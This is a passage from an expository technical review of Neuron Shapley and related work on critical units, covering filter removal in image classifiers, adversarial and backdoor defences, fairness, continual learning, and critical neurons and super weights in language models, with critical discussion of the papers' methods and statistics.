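The dropout network was also more robust. It kept working after losing nearly half of its filters, starting with the lowest-scoring ones, and its accuracy fell more slowly as they removed filters from the top. But after 30 removals from the top it had failed too. Those 30 are 1% of SqueezeNet's 2,976 filters, a fraction about six times as large as in Inception-v3. (For SqueezeNet, failure means an accuracy of 40% or 60%.)

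The network performs poorly without these 30 filters, even though it was trained with half of its filters missing, because dropout removes filters at random. In a typical training step, about 15 of the 30 critical filters were still working. The chance that all 30 were missing at once is about one in a billion, so the network was almost certainly never trained without this particular set.

The experiment compares only two networks, so some of the difference between them could come from chance in training rather than dropout. The dropout network is also less accurate before any filters are removed, so dropout is not the only difference between the two. These problems affect the difference between the networks' curves more than the finding that 30 removals suffice for both.

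### Comparison with neuron conductance

Neuron conductance scores filters without removing any. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced it as an extension of integrated gradients, a method for measuring how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. Both methods start from a black image $x'$ and fade in the real image $x$ gradually, so that at stage $\alpha$ the network sees $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. As the image fades in, the output $y$ of a hidden unit changes, and so does the network's score $F$ for the predicted class. Conductance adds up the part of the change in $F$ that passes through $y$:

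$$\text{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Here $i$ runs over the numbers that make up the image. The first form is the original definition, and the second follows from the chain rule. A filter's conductance is the sum over all positions in its channel.

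An example from Dhamdhere and colleagues shows why they follow the whole fade rather than take the gradient at the end. Suppose the input $x$ is a single number that rises from 0 to 1, a unit computes $y = 2x$, and $F$ equals $y$ up to a ceiling of 1. (They print this as a maximum, but the example only works with a minimum.) At $x = 1$, $y$ is past the ceiling, so a small change in $y$ doesn't change $F$ and the gradient is zero. Conductance is 1, because $F$ rose from 0 to 1 entirely through $y$ during the first half of the fade.

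The conductances in any single layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. This property, called completeness, resembles the efficiency of Shapley values but applies to each layer separately. Every layer therefore has the same total conductance, regardless of how many filters it has. On average, a filter in the first layer, which has 32 channels, has 64 times the conductance of a filter that produces one of the last block's 2,048 output channels. The individual scores also depend on how the image fades in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that for such methods the total depends only on the start and end points, while the way it is divided depends on the path between them.

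Conductance was meant mainly to explain single predictions. In a test on GoogLeNet, an earlier version of Inception, Dhamdhere and colleagues ranked 5,484 filters separately for each of 100 images and removed them starting with the highest-ranked. On average, the network's answer for an image changed after 3.7 filters were removed, and no image needed more than 16. Ghorbani and Zou needed one ranking for the whole data set, so they averaged the conductances over 100 random images. It took 59 removals in that order to reduce Inception-v3 to chance accuracy, about twice as many as with the Shapley ranking.

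In the published reviews of Ghorbani and Zou's paper, a referee called this comparison unfair because Neuron Shapley had used 25,000 images and conductance only 100. Conductance's 100 images could cover at most 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Neuron Shapley drew 128 images for each of its 3,000 removal orders, so it used each of its 25,000 images about 15 times on average.

In their reply, the two defended using 100 images, saying that the original conductance study had used the same number and that both methods then took about the same amount of computation. They also repeated the test with 200 images, and the number of removals fell only from 59 to 57, so the sample size is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If every further doubling also reduced the number by two, conductance with 25,000 images would still need about 43 removals. But this estimate extrapolates from only two measurements,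 and 200 images still leave out most of the classes.

Matching the computation is a weaker defence, because the implementation of conductance was slow. The first form of the formula needs the gradient of every filter's output with respect to the image. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) notes that this can be slow with standard software, probably because the software is optimised for the gradient of one output with respect to many inputs. The second form avoids this problem. It comes from *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018), which the referee recommended. At each step of the fade, one forward pass gives every filter's output, and one backward pass gives $\partial F/\partial y$ for every filter. The differences in output between successive steps approximate $dy/d\alpha$.

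With the 50 steps Ghorbani and Zou used, each image would then need about 50 gradient computations, however many filters there are. All 25,000 images would need about 1.25 million, compared with the 46 million they reported for 100 images. They replied that the recommended method has a similar computational complexity to their own implementation, which is hard to reconcile with this count. They seem to have had more than enough computing power to compare the methods on equal numbers of images.

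The two methods also measured different things. Accuracy depends on which class has the highest score, whereas conductance measures how much a filter contributes to the score of one class. A filter that raises the scores of all classes equally can have high conductance and no effect on accuracy. Neuron Shapley used accuracy as its performance measure $V$, and the removal test also measures accuracy, so one would expect Neuron Shapley to do better. Being able to choose $V$ is an advantage of the method, but the difference in measures means that the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of averaging over coalitions.

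The conductance result helps with the missing control. Ghorbani and Zou don't report where the filters with the highest conductance are, but many are probably in early layers, because conductance favours narrow layers on average. If so, the comparison between 30 and 59 removals is closer to a layer-matched test than the comparison with random filters, and it suggests that the choice of filters within those layers matters too.

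### Simpler ways to find a critical set

For overall accuracy, Ghorbani and Zou compared their ranking only with conductance and random removal, not with the leave-one-out score, which is the most obvious alternative. As the section on sampling showed, truncation means the Shapley estimate averages a filter's effect over networks that still have more than nine tenths of their filters, so the two rankings might closely agree on the top filters. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the collapse depends on using Shapley values. Measuring every leave-one-out score on all 25,000 images would take about 430 million image evaluations, compared with up to 576 million for the Shapley run if it needed 4.5 million batches of 128.

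Another referee found it strange that Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters individually and then judged the scores by removing a whole set. If the aim is to find a small set whose removal destroys the network, one can search for it directly. A greedy search would remove the filter whose removal does the most damage, test all the remaining filters again in the damaged network, and repeat. Thirty rounds would take about 516,000 evaluations of $V$, roughly a ninth as many as the Shapley run. With the same total computation, each evaluation could use about 1,100 images instead of 128.

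A greedy search that re-scores the remaining filters after each removal would account for interactions that a fixed ranking misses. If two top filters can replace each other, removing one makes the other more important, and its new score would reflect that. The search might therefore find a critical set of fewer than 30 filters. The experiment shows that removing these 30 is enough to have this effect, but not that 30 is the smallest possible number or that no other set would work.

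### Evidence from other networks

No independent group seems to have repeated the removal test, on Inception-v3 or any other architecture. The published evidence that Neuron Shapley finds such small critical sets comes from the original paper, which tested Inception-v3 and the two versions of SqueezeNet. Later studies have used Shapley values for filters in other convolutional networks, but for different purposes. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, for example, uses them to find filters that a network can do without, in order to make it smaller and faster.

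The most closely related work is *HINT* (2022), which computed Shapley values for the units in single layers of VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. It measured performance by how well a concept such as "animal" or "mammal" could be detected from a layer's units. The scores for "animal" fell less steeply from the top unit down in ResNet-50 than in VGG-16 and Inception-v3, which *HINT* interprets as a sign that ResNet-50's units depend more on working together. If the same holds for classification accuracy, removing a few top filters might damage ResNet-50 less than the other two, but this remains untested.

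*HINT* gave positive scores for "animal" to 711 of the 768 units in one layer of Inception-v3. This can be consistent with the result that only a few filters matter, because a positive score can be very small and *HINT* treats each layer as a separate game.

*NeuCEPT* (2022) tested several methods for finding critical neurons in LeNet, a small network for recognising digits, and in VGG. It protected the selected neurons instead of removing them, and added noise to the others, with less noise for neurons that a method had scored as more important. If the important neurons carry the information, the network should keep its accuracy. Different methods selected different neurons but could give similar average accuracy, though the differences in accuracy were clearer for individual classes. Good results in such a test therefore don't show that a method has found the one correct set, which is a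 reason for caution about removal tests too.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some single units were important for most classes, some for only a few, and some for none. It also retrained a damaged network, which Ghorbani and Zou did not do. The network recovered to within four percentage points of its original accuracy, even after losing about 80% of the filters in its most important layers. It is unknown whether Inception-v3 would recover similarly after losing its top 30 filters.

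## Critical filters for one class, one task or one attack

The 30 filters whose removal destroys Inception-v3's accuracy were ranked by their contribution to overall accuracy, the performance measure $V$. With a different $V$, the same algorithm gives different scores and may find a different critical set. Ghorbani and Zou changed $V$ to look for filters that matter for a single class of images, for an attack on the network, or for errors on particular groups of people.

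ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of each class, so overall accuracy is the average of the network's recall on the thousand classes, where recall is the fraction of a class's images that the network labels correctly. Because Shapley values are additive, a filter's overall score is likewise the average of its thousand class scores, apart from the effect of truncation. Suppose a filter scores 0.05 for recall on zebras and zero for every other class. Its overall score is 0.00005, about the same as the average filter's 0.00004, so its importance for zebras can't be seen in the overall ranking.

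### Recognising one class

For these experiments, $V$ is recall on the chosen class. Ghorbani and Zou first exclude the 20% of filters with the highest overall scores, about 3,440 of the 17,216, and then search for the top 100 among the rest. They show results for carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell. Removing the top 40 filters for any of these classes ruins the network's ability to recognise that class, while its accuracy over all classes stays about the same.

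Ghorbani and Zou also ranked the filters by weight size, response strength and leave-one-out score. Overall, removing the filters ranked highest by Shapley value reduced recall more effectively than using any of these rankings. This is the paper's only comparison with leave-one-out scores, and it puts them at a disadvantage. The scores were computed on 25 images of each class and tested on another 25, so recall can change only in steps of 0.04. Removing one filter from the intact network will usually not change the answer for any of the 25 images, which leaves most filters tied at zero. The Shapley estimate averages over many networks with other filters already removed, where removing one more is more likely to change an answer.

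A referee asked for a comparison with neuron conductance, the gradient-based method from the previous section. Ghorbani and Zou ran it for carousels and gave the results in their reply, which NeurIPS published. The 95% intervals in this table come from Wilson's formula for a proportion:

| Filters removed | Recall, Shapley ranking | 95% interval | Recall, conductance ranking | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
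| 10 | 20% (5 of 25 images) | 9% to 39% | 64% (16 of 25) | 45% to 80% |
| 20 | 8% (2 of 25) | 2% to 25% | 40% (10 of 25) | 23% to 59% |

The intervals for 10 removals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test images. But carousel is one of a thousand classes, and Ghorbani and Zou don't explain how they chose it or the other three.

The images that activate the top filters fit their classes. One of the critical filters for zebras responds to diagonal stripes. For dumbbells, one filter responds to dumbbell-like shapes and another to people with bare arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often show someone lifting them. The network seems to use the arms as evidence for the dumbbell.

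Recall is an incomplete measure of recognition because it doesn't count images of other things that the network wrongly labels "carousel". A network that labeled every image "carousel" would have a recall of 100%. A filter can therefore get a high score by making that label more likely for all images, even if it doesn't help the network tell carousels from anything else.

### How much of the specificity comes from the exclusion

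The exclusion step largely ensures that overall accuracy holds. Removing 20 random filters has no effect on it, and removing 40 filters from the 80% with the lowest overall scores should do little damage, whichever class they were chosen for. The collapse in recall is informative because the exclusion can't explain it. It shows that the network can lose the ability to recognize a class even if all of the filters with the highest overall scores are still in place.

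Overall accuracy is also a poor test of whether the damage is limited to one class. If the network lost all ability to recognise dumbbells, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, and losing ten classes would lower it by at most one point. Removing the dumbbell filters could therefore also have ruined recognition of barbells, and removing the police van filters could have ruined recognition of ambulances, without visibly changing overall accuracy. Recall on the most similar classes would have been a better check, but Ghorbani and Zou don't report it.

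Luck also partly determines which filters the step excludes. The search for overall accuracy was meant to find the top 100 filters, but the exclusion needs the top 3,440. With 3,000 removal orders, the sampling error for an ordinary filter is about as large as the average score, so the ranking is unreliable that far down. The step will therefore have missed some filters that many classes need and excluded some specialised ones.

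Ghorbani and Zou found that class-specific filters are more common in the deeper layers. This may be partly because they excluded the filters with the highest overall scores, which tend to be in the early layers. Ranking filters for the same classes without this exclusion would show how large the effect is.

Evidence from another network suggests that specificity doesn't depend on an exclusion step. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 filters of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy on a given class. They measured accuracy on a balanced test of distinguishing the class from all others, in which guessing scores 50%. Unlike recall, this measure also penalises images wrongly assigned to the class.

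| Filters removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important filters for a class reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%. Bau and colleagues looked at only the last convolutional layer, where one would expect the most specialised filters, so a ranking over all layers might still need an exclusion step. They used leave-one-out scores, which evidently work well enough for this purpose with more images.

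Even here the damage extended beyond one class. A fall of 0.7 percentage points over 365 classes equals losing about two and a half classes completely, and "ski resort" can account for only one of them. The four most important filters for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, which other scenes also contain. Bau and colleagues found that different classes rely on different, overlapping combinations of filters, which suggests that each class has its own combination of shared filters. The damage to other classes also agrees with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, where removing a single unit barely affected overall accuracy but significantly damaged some classes.

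One can also build the comparison with other classes into the score instead of excluding filters. *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* (2025) does this to make a network forget a class after a request to delete its data. It compares each filter's strongest responses to images of that class with its strongest responses to images of all other classes, and prunes the filters that favour the class most. This takes little computation, but a strong response doesn't prove that the network needs the filter. Neuron Shapley could make a similar comparison by setting $V$ to recall on the class minus accuracy on the others. By additivity, each filter's score would then be the difference between its scores for the two measures.

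### Filters that an attack uses

Ghorbani and Zou used a difference of this kind to study adversarial attacks, which change an image so slightly that a person hardly notices but the network misclassifies it. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the network's gradients to find the direction in which to change each pixel, takes a small step and repeats. They ran 30 steps and limited the total change to 16 of the 255 brightness levels. The attack succeeds if the network assigns the image to a wrong class that they picked at random beforehand. They defined

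$$V = \text{attack success rate} - \text{accuracy on unaltered images}$$

so a filter gets a high score if it contributes more to the attack's success than to ordinary accuracy.

The rank correlation between these scores and those for overall accuracy was only 0.3. Ghorbani and Zou take this as a sign that the filters interact differently on altered images. But subtracting accuracy also lowers the correlation, because a filter that contributed equally to both would score zero here, however high its ordinary score. Sampling error lowers it further, because most of the 17,216 filters score close to zero and their order is partly random in both rankings.

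It is also unclear how they truncated the removal orders. The intact network's $V$ is about 1 − 0.74 = 0.26, barely above the 20% threshold they give for Inception-v3. That threshold could end an order after very few removals, so they probably used another rule.

Removing the 16 highest-scoring filters reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among a thousand classes. The modified network correctly classified a large share of the altered images. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74% to 67%.

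Two referees for Ghorbani and Zou's paper asked whether the altered images had been computed in advance for the original network. One wrote that this would make the result much less surprising. PGD fits each alteration to the gradients of one network, so any substantial change to that network might make the alteration ineffective. Ruling this out would require removing 16 other filters that reduce ordinary accuracy by the same amount and testing the same images. The comparison with conductance comes closest to such a control. Removing the 20 filters ranked highest by conductance was equally effective against the attack, although it reduced ordinary accuracy to 53.2%. The 16 filters are therefore not the only ones whose removal defeats the altered images.

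Ghorbani and Zou concede in the published paper that the modified network is still vulnerable to a new attack designed for it. This undermines the claim in their reply to the referees that a small subset of neurons is responsible for the network's vulnerability. The 16 filters seem to be only the ones that a particular set of alterations relied on.

Ghorbani and Zou still see a use for the method against attackers who have no access to the network. They tested images altered to fool other architectures, and the attacks' success rate fell by 37% on average. They don't say whether this drop is relative or in percentage points. A referee objected that "black-box" attackers can normally submit images and see the network's answers, even though they can't see its weights. Many attacks work this way, and the experiment apparently included none of them.

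### Backdoors

Removing filters makes more sense as a defence if the attacker can't adapt afterwards. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the network gives the attacker's chosen answer when an image contains a trigger, such as a small coloured square, and otherwise behaves normally. The trigger is fixed after training. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (Guan, Tu and colleagues, 2021) sets $V$ to the rate at which the trigger works and prunes the neurons with the highest scores.

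The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the first step is to reconstruct it. For each class, an optimiser looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign any image to that class. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the others, it is probably the attacker's target. In a test on traffic signs, pruning about 1% of the neurons reduced the trigger's success rate to 0.4% and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. The method also briefly retrains the network on the available clean images, as few as one per class, so the improvement may not come from pruning alone.

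Guan and colleagues made two changes to the estimator. One is to discard the remaining neurons' contributions, instead of recording zeros, when an order falls below the threshold. They explain that with few orders, recording zeros underestimates important neurons that happen to come late. For Inception-v3, discarding would remove the error of about 6% that arises because some filters are measured more often than others. It would also make every score about eleven times as large, without changing the ranking.

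The second change puts the neurons with the highest current scores near the front of most removal orders, so that the algorithm measures them more often. The orders are then no longer uniformly random, so the averages no longer estimate the Shapley value. The algorithm mostly measures a top neuron in networks that have lost other top neurons but little else. This may suit the defender, who is about to remove the top neurons together.

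### Accuracy on different groups of people

In the fairness experiment, Ghorbani and Zou set $V$ to the accuracy of their gender classifier, a SqueezeNet, on PPB, a set of face photographs that represents black women, white women, black men and white men equally. They removed the filters with the most negative scores, which lower this accuracy most on average, and tested the result on the half of the photographs that they hadn't used for scoring. Average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, and accuracy on black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. Accuracy on the original celebrity photographs fell only slightly. Removing 105 filters chosen by conductance instead raised the average on PPB to 88.7%. But if the four groups are equal in size, average accuracy on the other three was 95.0% both before and after the Shapley-based removal. Ghorbani and Zou also report a substantial improvement for white women,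 so accuracy on men must have fallen to offset this. Some of the gain may therefore come from the network classifying more faces as female, rather than getting better at telling women from men.

### Freezing the top filters for each task

Shapley Neuron Valuation (SNV), which Vahedifar and colleagues published in May 2026, uses the ranking to protect filters instead of removing them, so that a network learning one task after another doesn't forget the earlier ones. In their largest experiment, ResNet-18 learns ImageNet's thousand classes in groups. After each group, SNV scores the filters by their contribution to accuracy on that group and freezes the weights of the top 20%, which the network can still use for later tasks.

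Each task has its own $V$, so the top filters can also be compared between tasks. For two tasks, the number of filters selected for both, divided by the number selected for at least one, was typically between 0.3 and 0.5. If the two selections are the same size, 46% to 67% of one task's filters were also selected for the other. If the choices were unrelated, that share would be 20%. Many of the filters that matter for one group of classes evidently matter for other groups too.

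The search that selects the critical filters has a flaw. Its confidence intervals depend only on the sample variance, so the algorithm as printed drops a filter after a single measurement, as the section on bandits explained.

Requiring a minimum number of measurements would reduce the problem without solving it. If a filter affects accuracy in only one coalition out of five, there is a 41% chance that its first four measurements are all zero. If the algorithm checks the filter at that point, it drops the filter with an estimate of zero. The filter can never return, because its interval will have no width even if the $k$-th largest estimate changes. These zeros occur because removing a filter often leaves accuracy on the validation images unchanged. They don't come from truncation, since SNV skips truncated measurements, as Guan and colleagues do.

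SNV nevertheless did better on ImageNet than the other methods that store no old images. NFL+ freezes parameters without scoring them, and WSN learns a separate subnetwork for each task. The table shows average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training:

| Number of tasks | SNV, task unknown | NFL+, task unknown | SNV, task known | NFL+, task known | WSN, task known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
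| 10 | 41.3% | 38.4% | 57.8% | 51.4% | 48.7% |
| 20 | 34.2% | 31.5% | 50.5% | 45.8% | 43.2% |
| 50 | 25.6% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 37.2% | 35.4% |

"Task known" means the network is given the group an image belongs to and chooses only among the classes in that group.

The first number in the table is doubtful. Vahedifar and colleagues report that SNV leads by 2.88 percentage points with ten unknown tasks, both in the paper and in the abstract on the website of ICML, the conference that accepted it. But their table of computing requirements lists SNV's accuracy in the same experiment as 39.42%, and the accuracies they list for the ten tasks also average 39.4%. That would reduce the lead to one point. NFL+ varied by 3.85 points from run to run, so with ten runs a one-point lead could easily be chance.

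The claim that SNV hardly forgets anything is also wrong when the task is unknown. Vahedifar and colleagues report a backward transfer (the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks by the end of training) of −0.05. But in their own list, accuracy on the first task fell from 78.0% to 21.2%, and the average change over the first nine tasks was about −32 percentage points. That is somewhat less forgetting than with NFL+, for which they report −37.78. When the task is known, the network can use only the filters frozen for that task, and SNV forgets nothing.

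None of this shows that the Shapley ranking is responsible for the improvement. The one ablation of the estimator, on the smaller data set CIFAR-100, compares plain sampling with the versions that add truncation and the bandit:

| Estimator | Total time | Accuracy | Variation of the scores between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 97 minutes | 54.92% | 0.008 |
| With truncation | 73 minutes | 54.84% | 0.012 |
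| With truncation and the bandit | 62 minutes | 54.70% | 0.018 |

The scores became more than twice as variable, yet accuracy fell by only 0.22 points. This supports using the faster estimator, but it also suggests that the exact ranking doesn't matter much. When Vahedifar and colleagues trained without the freezing mask, performance collapsed. This shows that freezing is essential, but not that the Shapley values choose the right filters to freeze.

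They argue that the comparison with WSN isolates the contribution of the Shapley ranking. But WSN selects individual weights rather than whole filters, so the two methods differ in more than the ranking. A better ranking should also help most when the network can keep only a few filters, yet on CIFAR-100 with ten known tasks, SNV led by 15.8 points when each task could use half of the network and by 12.1 points when it could use only 3%. A direct test would freeze the same number of filters in each task, chosen at random or by the size of their weights, and leave everything else in SNV unchanged.

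## Concentrated importance in language models and other networks

The critical filters described so far all belong to image classifiers. Researchers have since reported far smaller critical sets in language models, in one case a single weight among billions. They found these sets without using Shapley values, so their results help show whether concentrated importance is specific to the networks and ranking that Ghorbani and Zou used.

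A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each token from those before it. Most current models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, and pass it through dozens of layers that each add to those numbers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) expands the token's list to several times its length, applies an activation function and shrinks the result to the original length. The weight matrix that shrinks it is called the down-projection, and its output is added directly to the list that all later layers use. Each position in one of these lists is a channel, the nearest equivalent of a filter's output in an image network.

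The usual performance measure is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Lower is better. A model that guessed evenly among 128,000 possible tokens would have a perplexity of 128,000, but there is no upper limit, because a model can be worse than guessing if it gives high probabilities to the wrong tokens.

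### The study of 21 models

The most extensive search for critical units covers 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, ran each model on a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, then ran it 100 more times with random noise added to the numbers that represent the tokens. A neuron's score is the average absolute change in its activation:

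$$\text{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|A_s - A_{s,i}\right|$$

Here $A_s$ is the activation of neuron $s$ without noise and $A_{s,i}$ is its activation in the $i$-th noisy run. They then set the highest-scoring neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold. The score doesn't measure performance, and it favours neurons with large activations because it isn't scaled to a neuron's usual range.

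The table shows nine of the models, with perplexity measured on other Wikipedia text:

| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.54 | 3,850,000 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.86 | 22,100 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13 | 8.24 | 95,100 | 4.1 |
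| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 18.18 | 1,760,000 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 | 9.75 | 96,400 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 4 | 7.69 | 2,390 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 | 3.3 |

Qin and colleagues found that disrupting the critical neurons raised perplexity by up to 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B and by about three in a 72-billion-parameter model. Their abstract combines the two results, saying that the disruption can make a 72B model collapse, with perplexity rising by up to 20 orders of magnitude. Gemma-7B chooses among about 256,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a perplexity of about 256,000. A perplexity of 10²¹ shows only that the damaged model is extremely confident in wrong tokens, and it could hardly be less useful than a model that guesses uniformly.

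Qwen2.5-32B is an exception to the general pattern. It took 45 neurons to raise its perplexity to 101, and when Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold rise instead of a tenfold one, their search found no set of up to 1,000 neurons that achieved it.

### What counts as a neuron

The claim that three neurons out of "over 1.1 billion" are enough depends on how one counts neurons. The study's rates imply 51 million in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 233 million in Qwen2.5-7B. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, count only 1.29 million in the same 7B model. Counting each channel of the attention and MLP projections once, based on the model's layer widths, gives their number.

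The larger count seems to include each channel many times. In Qwen2.5-7B, the projections, the activation function and the layer's output have about 2.0 million channels in total, and 233 million is 115 times that. The ratio is also about 115 for the 0.5B, 3B and 14B models in the family. Qin and colleagues therefore probably counted every channel once per token in a text of about 115 tokens, although the passage they describe has 30. If so, the 72B model has about 10 million channels, and three are still a tiny fraction of them. The study defines a neuron only by its layer and an index, so it is unclear whether zeroing a "neuron" meant zeroing a channel throughout the text or at one token only.

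### Sudden failure

Perplexity stayed nearly normal as Qin and colleagues removed the first few neurons, then jumped. To find out why, they tested every combination of the four critical neurons in two small models:

| Neurons set to zero | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
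| All four | 1,590,000 | 387,000 |

Any one of the four is nearly enough to keep the model working. They are redundant in the same way as filters A and B, so leave-one-out scores would miss this too. Qin and colleagues conclude that their method finds the minimal set. The table shows that no neuron in these two sets is superfluous, but the search tests only the top of one ranking, so a smaller set that includes other neurons could exist.

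This also reduces the apparent conflict with older work on image networks. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removing a single unit barely changed overall accuracy, just as removing a single critical neuron from these two Llama models barely changes perplexity. A small set of units can be critical even if each one matters little alone, so experiments on single units can't rule out such a set.

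Most of the critical neurons were in down-projections, in the first and last few layers. To test whether location matters, Qin and colleagues zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in other parts of three small models. In attention, this raised perplexity sixfold at most. In the part of the MLP before the down-projection, it raised perplexity 17-fold in one Llama model and 37-fold in another. The researchers call these increases mild, although their own threshold for collapse is tenfold. Zeroing neurons there can therefore also break a model, but it takes many more of them than in the down-projections.

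They also compared rankings on three models of about 70 billion parameters. Removing up to 1,000 neurons at random, or in order of activation size or gradient size, raised perplexity only modestly. They argue that activation size measures how much work a neuron does rather than how much the model depends on it. However, Ji and colleagues found critical sets using a ranking based on activation size. They ranked neurons separately within each part of each layer and kept those that were highly active on all four prompts. These details may matter more than the choice between activation size and sensitivity to noise.

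### Super weights

A filter or channel involves many weights, but Yu and colleagues reported single weights whose removal raises a language model's perplexity by orders of magnitude. They named these super weights. To find them, they ran the model once, looked for unusually large activations at a down-projection, and traced each spike to the weight that caused it.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published super weights of five models. The accuracy is for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with usually four options, on which guessing scores about 25%:

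| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Mistral-7B is the clearest evidence that a language model can depend on one tiny part. Redundancy in the model doesn't make up for losing that part, which is much smaller than anything Neuron Shapley scores.

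In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in the down-projections and saw no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but they had changed both the models and how they chose the weights. The test shows that a large weight isn't always critical, but these models could still have other weights that are. In one of the five, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Qin and colleagues raised perplexity from 12 to 401 by zeroing 11 neurons.

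Super weights helped explain an older observation. According to Subramanian and colleagues, Dettmers and colleagues documented in 2022 that a few channels in large transformers, known as outlier dimensions, have far larger values than the rest, and that a model's quality suffers if storing its numbers at lower precision loses these values. Sun and colleagues showed in 2024 that some of these values stay constant and in the same place whatever the input. Yu and colleagues then traced the outliers to single weights. Subramanian and colleagues found that the same nine weights in OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 texts they tried.

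### Zero or a typical value

If an activation is the same for every input, replacing it with its mean changes nothing, while replacing it with zero may ruin the model's performance. Zero ablation and the mean ablation that Ghorbani and Zou meant to use could therefore give opposite results for the same unit. The experiments on super weights and on the 21 models all used zero ablation.

One result suggests that the value used to replace a neuron's activation matters. Qin and colleagues scaled the activations of the seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B. Halving them raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, but multiplying them by 0.3 raised it to 2,194. Setting them to zero raised it to 3.85 million, while reversing their sign raised it to just 26. The model seems to depend on these activations being large, almost regardless of their sign. Fixing them at a typical value might therefore do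 little harm, but Qin and colleagues didn't test this.

Ji and colleagues found 30 critical neurons among 1,245,184 in Llama-3.1-8B and 90 in the version trained to follow instructions. Setting the 90 to zero reduced the model's scores to zero on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual arithmetic. Fixing each neuron at its average over the model's responses to the prompts used to find them had the same effect. These neurons have high activations that vary relatively little, yet the model evidently depends on that variation. This experiment is the closest parallel to the one on Inception-v3, because it replaces a set of whole units with constants near their means and measures accuracy.

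For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, Ji and colleagues report a set of 1,077 neurons, and Qin and colleagues report a set of 10. Ji and colleagues tested only a few cut-offs in their ranking and did not try to find the smallest sufficient set.

### Perplexity and accuracy can disagree

Removing two weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity more than 4,000-fold, yet the model still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly. The test picks the possible answer with the lowest perplexity, so a model can pass it even if it cannot write a sentence. When Ji and colleagues removed 126 neurons from Qwen3-8B, its perplexity on a collection of web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, but it scored zero on all four benchmarks. The tenfold criterion used for the 21 models would not have counted this as a collapse.

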